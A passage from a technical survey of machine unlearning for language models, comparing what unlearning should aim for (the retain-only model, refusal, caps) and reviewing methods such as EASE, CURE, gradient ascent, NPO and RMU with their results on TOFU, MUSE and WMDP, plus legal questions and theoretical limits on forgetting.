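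Some researchers ask for two of these targets at once. *ReLearn* (2025) requires that the altered language model never give the forgotten answer and, ideally, that it behave exactly like the retain-only model. In the example it cannot do both, because the retain-only model says "Bergen" 30% of the time. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a goal based only on behaviour, which is that the output should differ as much as possible from the unwanted response. Taken literally, this goal can reveal the secret, because if a chatbot sometimes guesses every other town on the coast but never Bergen, a patient user can work out which town is missing.

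Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* that the retain-only model is the right target, and they treat the others as substitutes for it. By this standard, a refusal is correct only if the retain-only model would also refuse, and a uniform spread is correct only if that model would give every answer equal probability. A cap is correct only if that model gives the capped answers almost no probability.

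### What a cap costs

Cong and colleagues prove a lower limit on the distance between a capped system and the retain-only model. Let ρ be the probability that the retain-only model gives to the suppressed answers as a group, and α the most that the cap allows them. If α is smaller than ρ, then

total variation distance ≥ ρ − α

KL divergence ≥ ρ ln(ρ/α) + (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − α))

The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each answer, weighted by the answer's probability under the retain-only model. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

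In the example, ρ is 0.3 and α is 0.05, so the total variation distance is at least 0.25 and the divergence is at least 0.3 ln 6 + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.95), or about 0.32 nats.

The first bound follows from the definition, since the suppressed answers are a set on which the two systems differ by at least 0.25. For the second, Cong and colleagues sort all answers into two groups, suppressed and not suppressed. Merging answers into groups cannot increase the divergence between the systems, so the divergence calculated over the two groups is a lower bound on the full divergence. A method can reach both bounds by giving Bergen a probability of exactly 0.05 and raising the probabilities of the other answers in proportion. "I don't know" would then rise from 0.50 to about 0.68.

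Refusing puts a system farther from the retain-only model. A system that refuses at least 95% of the time gives the three towns a combined probability of at most 0.05, while the retain-only model gives them 0.5, so the distance is at least 0.45.

The bound shows that two goals conflict, but not which is right. It also implies that any system within 0.1 of the retain-only model must say "Bergen" at least 20% of the time. If the novelist has asked a company to stop revealing her birthplace, this minimum is a reason to reject the retain-only target.

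### How much to suppress

A developer who uses a cap must also decide which answers it covers. If it covers only the word "Bergen", the chatbot can still call her birthplace Norway's second-largest city. If it covers every town in Norway, the chatbot can no longer pass on what the interview revealed. Cong and colleagues call this the suppression-scope dilemma.

*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured both failures on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. One fact to forget was that the father of the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer. After unlearning with the RMU method, the language model produced gibberish when asked about her by name, but still answered "civil engineer" when asked about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books".

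Across the benchmark, RMU cut the share of answers that revealed a forgotten fact from 98.25% to 4.00% for direct questions, but only from 15.60% to 14.55% for indirect ones. Another method, NPO, cut the share for indirect questions to 3.15%, but the model's score on questions about authors it was supposed to remember fell from 0.995 to 0.486.

Broad suppression is most likely to do damage close to the target. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025), a survey, therefore recommends measuring preservation twice, once over all other queries and once over queries next to the target. Leaks need a separate measure, because an average over retained content can miss them. Suppose the retain-only model never gave a certain answer, and the altered model gave it 5% of the time but kept all other answers in the same proportions. The divergence would be only about 0.05 nats. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) defines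 a retain error and a forget error for this reason.

### Subtracting what the forget set added

Cong and colleagues propose EASE, which aims to match the retain-only distribution without retraining. The forget set's contribution to each answer is the logarithm of the answer's original probability minus the logarithm of its retain-only probability. In the example, this is ln(0.90/0.30), or about 1.10, for Bergen and −2.81 for "I don't know". Subtracting these contributions from the original log probabilities would lower the first answer and raise the second to their retain-only probabilities.

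Computing them exactly would require the retain-only model, so EASE estimates them with two small networks. Each starts as a shortened copy of the original language model, and training changes only its small LoRA correction.

1. EASE picks out the retained examples that are most similar in meaning to the forget set.
2. The deletion assistant learns to predict the forget set and these neighbours. On other retained text, training pushes it towards a uniform distribution.
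3. The compensation assistant learns to predict only the neighbours, and training pushes it towards uniformity on everything else, including the forget set.
4. When a user asks a question, all three networks score each possible next token. EASE subtracts a multiple of the deletion assistant's scores from the original ones and adds a multiple of the compensation assistant's.

Subtracting the first assistant removes support for the forgotten facts but also for similar facts that should stay. Adding the second is meant to restore support for those similar facts. In one TOFU setting, replacing the neighbours with random retained examples cut EASE's overall score from 0.59 to 0.34, mostly because the method then damaged retained answers.

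Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only relative errors in the estimate matter. Cong and colleagues prove that if these errors are at most ε, the result is within 2ε nats of the retain-only distribution. If ε is 0.1, no probability is off by a factor of more than about 1.22. But nobody can measure ε without training the retain-only model.

On TOFU, Cong and colleagues tested four language models and removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Their main results cover two of the models, and EASE had the best overall score in five of the six settings. With Llama-2-7B and 1% of the authors removed, EASE scored 0.67 and the retrained model, which is the target, scored 0.64, so the score does not measure closeness to the target.

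TOFU's "forget quality" comes closer to that. It is the p-value of a test for differences between the altered and the retrained model on forgotten questions, and a high value means the test found little difference. In the same six settings, EASE came first or tied for first on this measure only when 1% of the authors had to be forgotten. With Llama-2-7B and 5% of the authors, EASE scored 0.92 and a rival, SimNPO, scored 0.99. But even measures of closeness can disagree. In the same setting, the divergence from the retrained model's results was 0.016 for EASE and 0.268 for SimNPO.

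Cong and colleagues also wrote 232 questions, each about one forgotten author and one retained author. They measured the word overlap between the answers and the forgotten facts on a scale from 0 to 1. EASE scored 0.245, 22% lower than ULD's 0.315. ULD is an older method with a single assistant. But the retrained model scored 0.282, so ULD was slightly closer to it than EASE. EASE did preserve a little more about the retained authors.

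MUSE, a benchmark in which language models must unlearn news articles or books, also gives mixed results. The table shows how well answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | News, forgotten | News, retained | Books, forgotten | Books, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.43 | 55.52 | 47.12 | 69.13 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 31.70 | 56.02 | 30.29 | 68.74 |
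| EASE | 32.31 | 49.85 | 6.00 | 57.65 |
| NPO | 32.90 | 46.51 | 0.00 | 23.71 |
| SimNPO | 60.43 | 50.10 | 30.11 | 60.13 |

On news, EASE scores almost the same as the retrained model on knowledge of the forgotten articles. On books, EASE scores far below the retrained model, while SimNPO comes within 0.2 points of it. Cong and colleagues treat lower as better for both scores on forgotten text, which rewards suppression beyond the target they argue for.

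Other work supports aiming at the retain-only distribution. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), methods that restored a language model's earlier predictions on the forgotten text ended at a divergence of about 2 to 4 from the retrained model. Methods that only made the text less likely, including NPO, ended at about 5 to 7, even after a search over 32 settings. These methods had made the text far less likely than it was under the retrained model.

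*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves that a system can reach the retain-only distribution without being told what to forget. The system trains repeatedly on a mixture of retained data, with weight α, and its own output, with weight 1. Each round divides its distance from the retain-only distribution by 1 + α. If α is 1, the probability of "Bergen" would fall from 0.90 to 0.60, then to 0.45, and continue towards 0.30. The proof assumes no sampling error.

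### Removing data and removing behaviour

*The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of unlearning. Data-level unlearning aims to reproduce the retain-only model. Knowledge-level unlearning should remove everything anyone could learn from the forgotten documents, even if other documents also contain it. The retain-only model can fail badly at removing that knowledge.

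Kim and colleagues found that TOFU's retain-only model revealed the forgotten facts in 23.75% of its answers to direct questions, although its training data did not include those facts. They attribute this to patterns that the invented authors share, and conclude that the retain-only definition is "not fully sufficient". One could defend the definition by arguing that a correct guess reveals nothing about the deleted data. On that view, a successful deletion should produce a rate of 23.75%, and a lower rate means the developer has suppressed guesses as well.

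Unlearning can also change an image classifier more than deleting the images from its training data would. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), classifiers retrained without certain images still scored about 38 and 63 out of 100 on those images in two data sets. The paper's proposed method lowered both scores to 0.

Deciding which data to delete can also be hard. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word when given the first half. They deleted those passages from the training data and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of them. Some of these had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, some overlapped with shorter fragments, and others followed a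 predictable pattern such as counting. Stricter filters, which also deleted partial matches, reduced the share to about 1%.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, make this a general objection to retraining as the "gold standard". Deleting every copyrighted picture of Spiderman leaves photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would be effective but absurd. They note that CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because those pictures include people's own photographs, for example from Disney World.

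If removal means changing behaviour, a developer doesn't need a perfect forget set. Kim and colleagues require that, for any question, the probability of an answer that reveals a listed fact stay below a small limit. Their system, CURE, leaves the language model unchanged. The model drafts an answer, a search finds the listed facts most relevant to the draft, and a small added component rewrites the draft if it reveals one of them. On TOFU, CURE reduced leaks to 2.25% of answers to direct questions and 4.80% of answers to indirect ones, with no loss in performance on retained authors.

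But CURE needs a list of the facts it is supposed to hide. Bogen and colleagues point out that output filters in general may have to keep the information they block. EASE has a version of this problem, since its deletion assistant trains on the forget set and the original weights stay unchanged. Its outputs are meant to follow the distribution that deletion would produce, but anyone with a copy of the weights could run the language model without the assistants.

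Neither approach ensures that the replacement is true. CURE described the civil engineer as "a renowned artist". When Cong and colleagues asked about an invented author's literary award, EASE made up a different prize and a different book, which counted as a good result because the answer had little in common with the forgotten one. The retain-only model also makes things up, so a faithful imitation of it reproduces its errors. This does no harm when the author is invented, but a real person who asked a company to delete her father's occupation could find that the model now gives a false one, and then have to file a second request to correct it.

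Removing knowledge also takes more than removing the passages that state it. Jia and colleagues generated new text that a language model could learn from the forget set but that was worded very differently, as fan fiction is from the novel it draws on. They tried two unlearning methods on three language models and three kinds of content, and compared the usual success measures on the forget set and the new text. The results differed clearly in 61.1% of cases, mostly because the new text seemed less thoroughly unlearned. This is strong evidence that the usual measures miss knowledge-level failures, but weaker evidence against data-level unlearning, because a retain-only model might also do well on such text after training on other fantasy novels.

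Inference raises the same question. According to *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, successful forgetting must also cover what a language model could infer from related facts it still has. A retain-only model would still draw such inferences, and it would also use whatever a user puts in the prompt. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) also aims for behaviour like that of the retain-only model. By that standard, a chatbot should name Bergen if the user pastes in the relevant page of the biography. Bogen and colleagues describe a case where such behaviour is harmful. A user supplies a few public details about someone whose data the developer has deleted, and the language model infers the person's health from what it knows about similar people.

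### What laws and safety rules might require

The target a law requires depends on what the person objects to. According to Bogen and colleagues, researchers commonly read the GDPR's right to erasure as covering trained language models, but this is still debated. If someone objects that a company used her data without consent, retraining without the data could settle her complaint, even if the chatbot can still guess facts about her. Suppressing its answers would not address that complaint. If she wants to keep strangers from learning her address, she needs suppression, and deleting one source may achieve nothing.

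Bogen and colleagues find some legal support for each view. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that when Google granted a request to remove search results about a person, it had to hide them in the EU versions of its search engine. Google did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. But California's privacy regulators treat a company's inference about a consumer as personal information if the company uses it to build a profile. Deleting the original records would not remove such inferences.

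According to Bogen and colleagues, a company accused of copying cannot disprove the claim by retraining without the plaintiff's work and showing that the retain-only model's output is just as similar, because other copies or derivative works may remain in the training data. A difference in output would not prove copying either. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two language models trained on the same data can answer differently. This also complicates retraining as a target, since a forget set determines a range of possible retain-only models.

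Dangerous knowledge may have no suitable forget set. A developer can delete the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, but Bogen and colleagues note that someone can derive formulas for toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, and deleting all of that would be excessive. A cap on dangerous answers avoids having to find their source, but someone must still recognise which answers are dangerous. The same explanation of a chemical reaction may be harmless when given to a student but dangerous when given to someone who needs only that step to complete a recipe.

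Bogen and colleagues conclude that in many cases people seem to care mainly about suppressing outputs, and that judges and regulators should expect reasonable efforts instead of perfect results. They also want policymakers to stop hoping for a language model that can do "everything but X". That hope is the simplest form of minimal change. They reject it because language models generalise, which makes them useful but also often lets them reconstruct what a small, targeted change was supposed to remove.

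## How unlearning methods work and what they cost

Most unlearning methods continue training a language model with a loss that falls as the unwanted answers become less likely. They differ mainly in how strongly they suppress those answers and in what they use to preserve the model's other behaviour.

### Gradient ascent and its successors

Ordinary training lowers the loss −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the language model gives to answer y after prompt x. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set, which amounts to minimising

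L<sub>GA</sub> = the average of log p(y | x) over the forget set

The formula has no term to protect other behaviour. It also has no minimum, because log p keeps falling as p approaches zero. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) traces the method's failures to this missing minimum. In the simplest case, p depends on a single score s through p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>), and the slope of log p is 1 − p. The slope is 0.1 when the answer has a probability of 0.9, and rises to 0.999 when the probability has dropped to 0.001. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on answers that are already very unlikely, and the weights keep drifting. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small Llama model that had to forget what an invented author's parents did for a living and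 afterwards repeated the word "always" when asked about them.

Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on a retain set, multiplied by a number λ:

L<sub>GD</sub> = L<sub>GA</sub> + λ × the average of −log p(y | x) over the retain set

The first term can still fall without limit, and according to Li, Wang and colleagues it tends to dominate the updates. A common variant replaces the retain term with the KL divergence from the original model's output on retained prompts. This variant is closer to the keep list of a change request, because it penalises departures from the old behaviour rather than from the correct answer.

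Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as it succeeds. Zhang and colleagues started from a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and dropped the better ones. With p<sub>0</sub> for the answer's original probability, the loss is:

L<sub>NPO</sub> = (2/β) × the average of log(1 + (p/p<sub>0</sub>)<sup>β</sup>) over the forget set

This loss can't go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of L<sub>GA</sub> times a weight, 2r<sup>β</sup>/(1 + r<sup>β</sup>), where r = p/p<sub>0</sub>. The weight starts at 1. If β is 1, it falls to 0.18 when the probability is a tenth of its original value and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. But it still moves towards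 collapse, and its formula has no term for retained behaviour, so developers usually add a retain term to NPO too. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) applies a similar idea to each token separately.

### Redirecting internal activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on a hidden state inside the network instead of on its output. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Write h for the hidden state at a chosen layer, h<sub>0</sub> for the original language model's hidden state on the same text, and u for a random direction fixed before training. The loss is:

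L<sub>RMU</sub> = the average of |h − cu|² over the forget set + α × the average of |h − h<sub>0</sub>|² over the retain set

The first term moves the state for forbidden text to a meaningless point, so later layers receive input they cannot use. The second term keeps the state for retained text where it was. The number c sets how far away the meaningless point is. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant that adjusts c to the length of the original state.

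Both terms in RMU's loss have a minimum of zero, so the loss can't decrease without limit as it can in gradient ascent. RMU works poorly when a harmless question produces nearly the same internal state as a forbidden one, because it can hardly change one state without changing the other. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for disturbing the whole state regardless of what its parts encode. According to *RA²* (2026), a model altered by unlearning can answer ordinary questions about retained knowledge well and still become unstable when a harmless prompt mentions something related to the forgotten topic.

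### Where the removed probability goes

Li, Wang and colleagues found that much of the probability unlearning takes from an answer goes to other wordings of the same answer, which they call the squeezing effect. In one example, the original model answered that Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author, typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. NPO cut that answer's probability score from 0.98 to 0.06, and the altered model then replied, "She mainly writes in English."

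A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose there are only three possible answers and training can change the score of each one separately. A step of gradient ascent with size η lowers the target's score by η(1 − p). It raises the score of every other answer by η times that answer's current probability, so the likeliest alternative gains most. With η = 1:

| | Original wording | Paraphrase | Unrelated answer |
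|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After one step | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| After three steps | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.10 |

The original wording has almost gone, yet the chance that a user learns the fact is still 0.90.

In a real network, all answers depend on the same weights, so lowering the probability of one wording might lower the others as well. Li, Wang and colleagues checked this by sampling many answers from the original language model, grouping them by probability and tracking each group through training. Gradient ascent and NPO both raised the probability of the most likely group at first. Gradient ascent later made those answers unlikely too, but they stayed likely under NPO. The NPO model's answers also resembled the original model's answers more than a retrained model's did.

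The proposed remedy penalises whatever the language model itself finds most likely. One version, BS-T, spreads the penalty over the likeliest next tokens, while the other, BS-S, samples whole answers and adds them to the forget set. With 5% of authors removed from Llama 3.1 8B, BS-S scored 0.60 on a combined measure of forgetting and utility, against 0.53 for NPO. With 10% removed, the scores were only 0.01 apart, at 0.64 and 0.63, though the difference was clearer when a language model acted as judge. The remedy can also suppress too much. In the example of the withdrawn biography, it could penalise "Stavanger" as a likely alternative to "Bergen", even though the retain-only model would sometimes give that answer.

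### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP test

| Test | What must go | Score for forgetting | Score for retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | Similarity to a retrained language model on questions about them | Questions about the other invented authors, real authors and the world |
| MUSE | News articles or books | Word-for-word recall, answers to questions, and signs that the text was in the training data | Questions about retained texts |
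| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25% | Usually MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects |

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each fictitious author. Because the authors are invented, the researchers know exactly which training text contains each fact. At first, GPT-4 gave most authors birth years in the 1970s and often used words like "echoes" and "shadows" in book titles, so the researchers specified such details in advance.

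TOFU computes forget quality from the truth ratio. For each question, this is the average probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded right answer, with both corrected for length. If the two probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5, the ratio is 0.2, which suggests that the language model is more likely to give the right answer than a wrong one. Forget quality compares these ratios with the retrained model's, so a method also scores worse if it makes an answer far too unlikely. The utility score combines three measures on each of the three retained sets: the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's own answer and the right one, and the truth ratio.

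MUSE also tests unlearning with larger forget sets and with several requests in a row. WMDP, unlike the other two, has no definite forget set. The task is to remove a whole area of knowledge from an ordinary language model, so there is no retain-only model to compare with, and success means accuracy near 25%. A model that produced only gibberish would also score near 25%, so the accompanying retention score is essential.

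### Scores on general benchmarks

Li, Wang and colleagues used WMDP to compare seven methods, each with some form of retain term, on Zephyr-7B, an older language model with 7 billion weights. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 45 | 58 |
| Gradient difference | 27 | 28 | 43 |
| NPO | 27 | 30 | 44 |
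| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 27 | 31 | 44 |
| WGA | 27 | 30 | 48 |
| BS-T | 26 | 28 | 52 |
| BS-S | 26 | 27 | 54 |
| RMU | 29 | 27 | 55 |

Guessing also gives about 25% on MMLU, so the original language model was 33 points above chance. Gradient difference lowered its score by 15 points, nearly half of that margin, while RMU lowered it by 3. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on the method, even when the forgetting looks much the same.

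*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports a similar spread for the newer Qwen3-8B. The model's MMLU score fell by 10.6 points with gradient ascent, by 4.9 with a method that changes internal representations, and by 2.5 (from 67.4% to 64.9%) with LOCUS, the paper's own method. The WMDP score was about 39 to 40% after each method, so the model still had much of the hazardous knowledge.

Unlearning can hurt performance much more on questions closer to what the language models had to forget. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) measured the word overlap between given and correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama-3.1-8B started at about 50 on both the forget set and the retain set. NPO lowered the forget score by 22.9 points and the retain score by 15.8. Gradient difference lowered them by 6.3 and 1.5, so it did less damage but left most of the forget set intact. On Qwen3-8B, gradient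 difference, NPO and a method with a KL term lowered the retain score by between 11.3 and 24.3 points, from 43.4.

RMU may preserve utility partly because its forgetting is shallow. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) also tested models with multi-step reasoning questions and attempts to recover the removed knowledge. In that comparison, RMU kept 99.2% of utility but did not remove the target knowledge effectively. None of the six methods did well on forgetting, robustness and utility together.

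Some recent results are more favourable. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that UNLEARN was the only one of seven methods to pass TOFU's test for forgetting on Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23 with utility close to the original. Shkabrii and Plant (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, train a language model so that its internal states carry less statistical information about the tokens to forget. Across eight settings, including personal information, hazardous knowledge and copyrighted books, they report the best average balance between forgetting and utility. In a test with deliberately poisoned training examples, theirs was the only method that made the poison undetectable while keeping utility near its original level. They also applied the method to language models with 70 billion weights, far larger than most in this field. These results are evidence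 that forgetting does not always greatly reduce utility, at least as measured by standard tests.

### Damage near the forgotten topic

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how damage from unlearning spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. After making the language model unlearn one set, they tested it on that set, on other passages about the same topic, and on the other nine topics. Their main measure is perplexity, which rises as the language model assigns lower probability to the actual text. A perplexity ratio of 2 means the typical probability of a token has halved.

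With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, the average ratio was 5.20 on the forgotten passages, 3.80 on other passages about the same topic and 2.42 on passages about the other topics. The order was the same for all three methods tested and for a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. NPO and a gentler method called UNDIAL did far less damage, but they raised perplexity on the forgotten passages by only 5 to 65%.

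Perplexity can rise without the model losing any facts, so after gradient ascent Su and colleagues also tested Llama with multiple-choice questions about the passages.

| Questions about | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forgotten passages | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Other passages on the same topic | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other topics | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

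The loss on other topics was nearly as large as the loss on the same topic. Here, gradient ascent seems to do some damage around the target and some everywhere.

Similarity inside the network also predicts the losses. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that retained examples change more when their internal representations are closer to those of the forget set. In *GONE* (2026), the probability of the right answer differed by 10% between the most and least similar quarters of the retained facts. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) argues that shared representations can spread damage even to people or things with no obvious connection to the request.

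A developer can estimate some of this damage in advance, but only for texts they think to check. Su and colleagues trained a simple predictor to estimate how much of the damage will reach a given text. It uses only features of that text and the forget set, such as how similar they are in meaning. For Llama and gradient ascent, the version that did best on topics left out of its training explained 82% of the variation on those topics, but only 57% on a further topic held back for a final test. Another version explained 79% and 71%.

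### What a retain set cannot detect

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for lost knowledge that standard tests miss. They first wrote harmless questions around keywords from the forgotten text. If that text explained how to mix two substances into a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to find questions that the unlearned model answered badly. A separate language model graded all the answers from 1 to 10.

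| Method | MMLU, before and after | Keyword questions, before and after | Searched questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.5%, 57.4% | 7.8, 4.5 | 7.7, 1.0 |
| NPO with a retain term | 53.5%, 53.6% | 7.3, 3.7 | 6.2, 1.2 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL term | 53.5%, 51.6% | 7.3, 2.3 | 6.1, 1.1 |
| LLMU, which also trains on mismatched answers | 53.5%, 51.2% | 7.3, 3.5 | 5.9, 1.1 |

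After RMU removed hazardous biology knowledge from a language model, the model could no longer explain coherently how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry, although its MMLU score dropped by only about one point.

In the last column, 98.7% of the searched questions got the lowest grade after RMU, but the search had kept only questions on which the altered model failed. The figure therefore proves that such questions exist but doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would meet one. The keyword questions are better evidence, because Ko and colleagues wrote them without looking at the altered model's answers. Of those 105 questions, 45.7% got the lowest grade after RMU.

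The methods other than RMU used TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, as the retain set. Scores on it rose after unlearning, from 0.560 to between 0.575 and 0.607. A developer who looked only at the retain set would have concluded that the model had improved.

Adding the newly found questions to the retain set didn't work well. Ko and colleagues tried this with LLMU for three rounds, starting again from the original language model each time. The average grade on keyword questions went from 3.5 to 6.1, then 2.4, then 4.7, and in every round a new search found questions with an average grade of about 1.1. Fine-tuning on the lost questions after unlearning brought the keyword grade back above 7, but harmful answers also returned, in 10% of cases with one loss and 90% with another.

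Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove that such losses can occur even when the model scores perfectly on the retain set. They study a simple classifier that scores each example by a weighted sum of the example's features. The unlearning method gives random labels to the examples to be forgotten, which pushes their scores towards zero, and keeps training on all the retained examples.

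Suppose a classifier uses two features, the one retained example has features (1, 0) and should score 2, and the forgotten example has features (1, 1). Retraining on the retained example alone, with the smallest weights that fit, gives the weights (2, 0). The unlearning method has to give the retained example a score of 2 and the forgotten example a score of 0, which requires the weights (2, −2). The two classifiers agree on the retained example, but for a new case with features (1, 0.5), the retrained classifier gives a score of 2 and the unlearned one a score of 1. In general, the difference depends on the part of the new case that lies along the forgotten examples, and more training on the retain set does not remove it.

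The proof assumes fixed features, at least as many weights as examples, and training that runs to its limit. A language model's features change during training, and the experiments used images, so the theorem helps explain the pattern in language models but doesn't guarantee it. The theorem does suggest a fix, because the discrepancy would disappear if the forgotten example's score went to 2, the score the retrained classifier gives it. Dolgova and Stich approximate that score with a small network trained on retained examples close to the forget set. In their image tests, this brought the altered classifier substantially closer to the retrained one, especially near the forgotten images.

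### Which scores to trust

The scores used to measure forgetting are also imperfect. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) evaluated twelve of them on small Llama models. They trained 30 models on TOFU facts in various forms and 30 without those facts, then measured how well each score separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The truth ratio reached 0.95, while word overlap with the correct answer reached only 0.79.

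A good score should also remain stable under small changes to the network, such as rounding its weights to save memory. Dorna and colleagues found that several privacy scores, which measure whether someone can tell that a text was in the training data, separated the two groups well but were unstable under such changes. The best overall measure was extraction strength, which reflects how much of an answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest.

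They also ranked eight unlearning methods on TOFU. The table shows four of them and the retrained model. Higher values are better in every column.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
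| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

Gradient difference has by far the highest score for forgetting but the lowest combined score, which is a harmonic mean and so falls close to zero when any one value does. It made the forgotten answers much less likely than they are after retraining, which itself shows that something has been removed.

Li, Wang and colleagues built on the same software but left privacy out of their combined score. In their TOFU results for a Llama model with 1 billion weights and 10% of the authors removed, NPO scored 0.58 and SimNPO 0.47, the opposite order. Dorna and colleagues themselves warn that different ranking schemes can produce very different rankings, so a claim that one method is best on TOFU means little without the scoring formula.

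### When forgetting must cost something

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, prove when a single training step must do harm. Let g<sub>f</sub> and g<sub>r</sub> be the gradients of the average loss on the forget set and the retain set, each pointing in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. A developer wants a change Δ to the weights, of length at most R, that raises the forget loss by at least Q without raising the retain loss:

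g<sub>f</sub> · Δ ≥ Q and g<sub>r</sub> · Δ ≤ 0

If Q is within reach of a step of that length, no such change exists exactly when

g<sub>f</sub> · g<sub>r</sub> > √(|g<sub>f</sub>|²|g<sub>r</sub>|² − Q²|g<sub>r</sub>|²/R²)

The condition is easier to understand as an angle between the two gradients. If the developer asks for half of the largest rise that a step of length R could produce, harm is unavoidable only when this angle is less than 30 degrees. If the forget and retain sets are identical, the angle is zero, so harm is certain.

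The theorem assumes steps so small that both losses change linearly, and it protects only the *average* retain loss. Protecting every retained example separately is harder. If g<sub>f</sub> is a sum of non-negative multiples of the retained examples' gradients, Farkas's lemma (a standard result on linear inequalities) implies that no small step can raise the forget loss without also raising the loss on some retained example. Similarly, a lossless edit to one layer is impossible when the edited key is a sum of multiples of the preserved keys.

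The limit may not bind at the start of unlearning. If training has reached an exact minimum of the total loss, the gradients from the forget and retain sets cancel. They therefore point in opposite directions, so the first step away from the forget set also lowers the retain loss. Conflict appears as unlearning continues. In tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Chen and colleagues found that the gradients became more aligned with each pass through the data, until further forgetting reduced performance on the retain set. Even their own method, HAMU, could not avoid this drop when the forget and retain sets were random samples of the same classes.

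HAMU follows the theorem's best direction at each step. On a version of TOFU with Llama-2-7B, it raised the forget loss and lowered the retain loss together, even when the retain set contained paraphrases of the forgotten facts. The limit did not constrain HAMU there, but this may be a sign of weak forgetting, because a language model that keeps the paraphrases still has the facts.

Repeated unlearning requests add another conflict. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) studies forget sets that all require changes along some of the same directions. If a method restricts changes in those directions, later unlearning works less well, and answers removed earlier can gradually return. The analysis depends on this overlap, which, according to the paper, is expected when the forget and retain data come from the same source.

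Unlearning faces a different kind of limit when the developer no longer has the retained data. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, study methods that receive only the trained system and the forget set, as plain gradient ascent does. For example, a learner that stores only the lowest passing exam mark would store 50 whether the passing marks were 50, 51 and 90 or 50, 80 and 90. Retraining without the 50 would give 51 in the first case and 80 in the second. A method that receives only the stored 50 and the request to forget it cannot determine which result is right.

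Radić and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the distance from retraining. If N data sets lead to the same trained system but to N clearly different retrained ones, the method must divide its probability among N targets, so at least one gets no more than 1/N. For support vector machines, a standard classifier, the retrained systems can lie arbitrarily far apart, so no fixed guarantee can cover every data set. The theorem assumes that the method leaves the system nearly unchanged when there is nothing to forget. Without this assumption, the method could return the same output every time.

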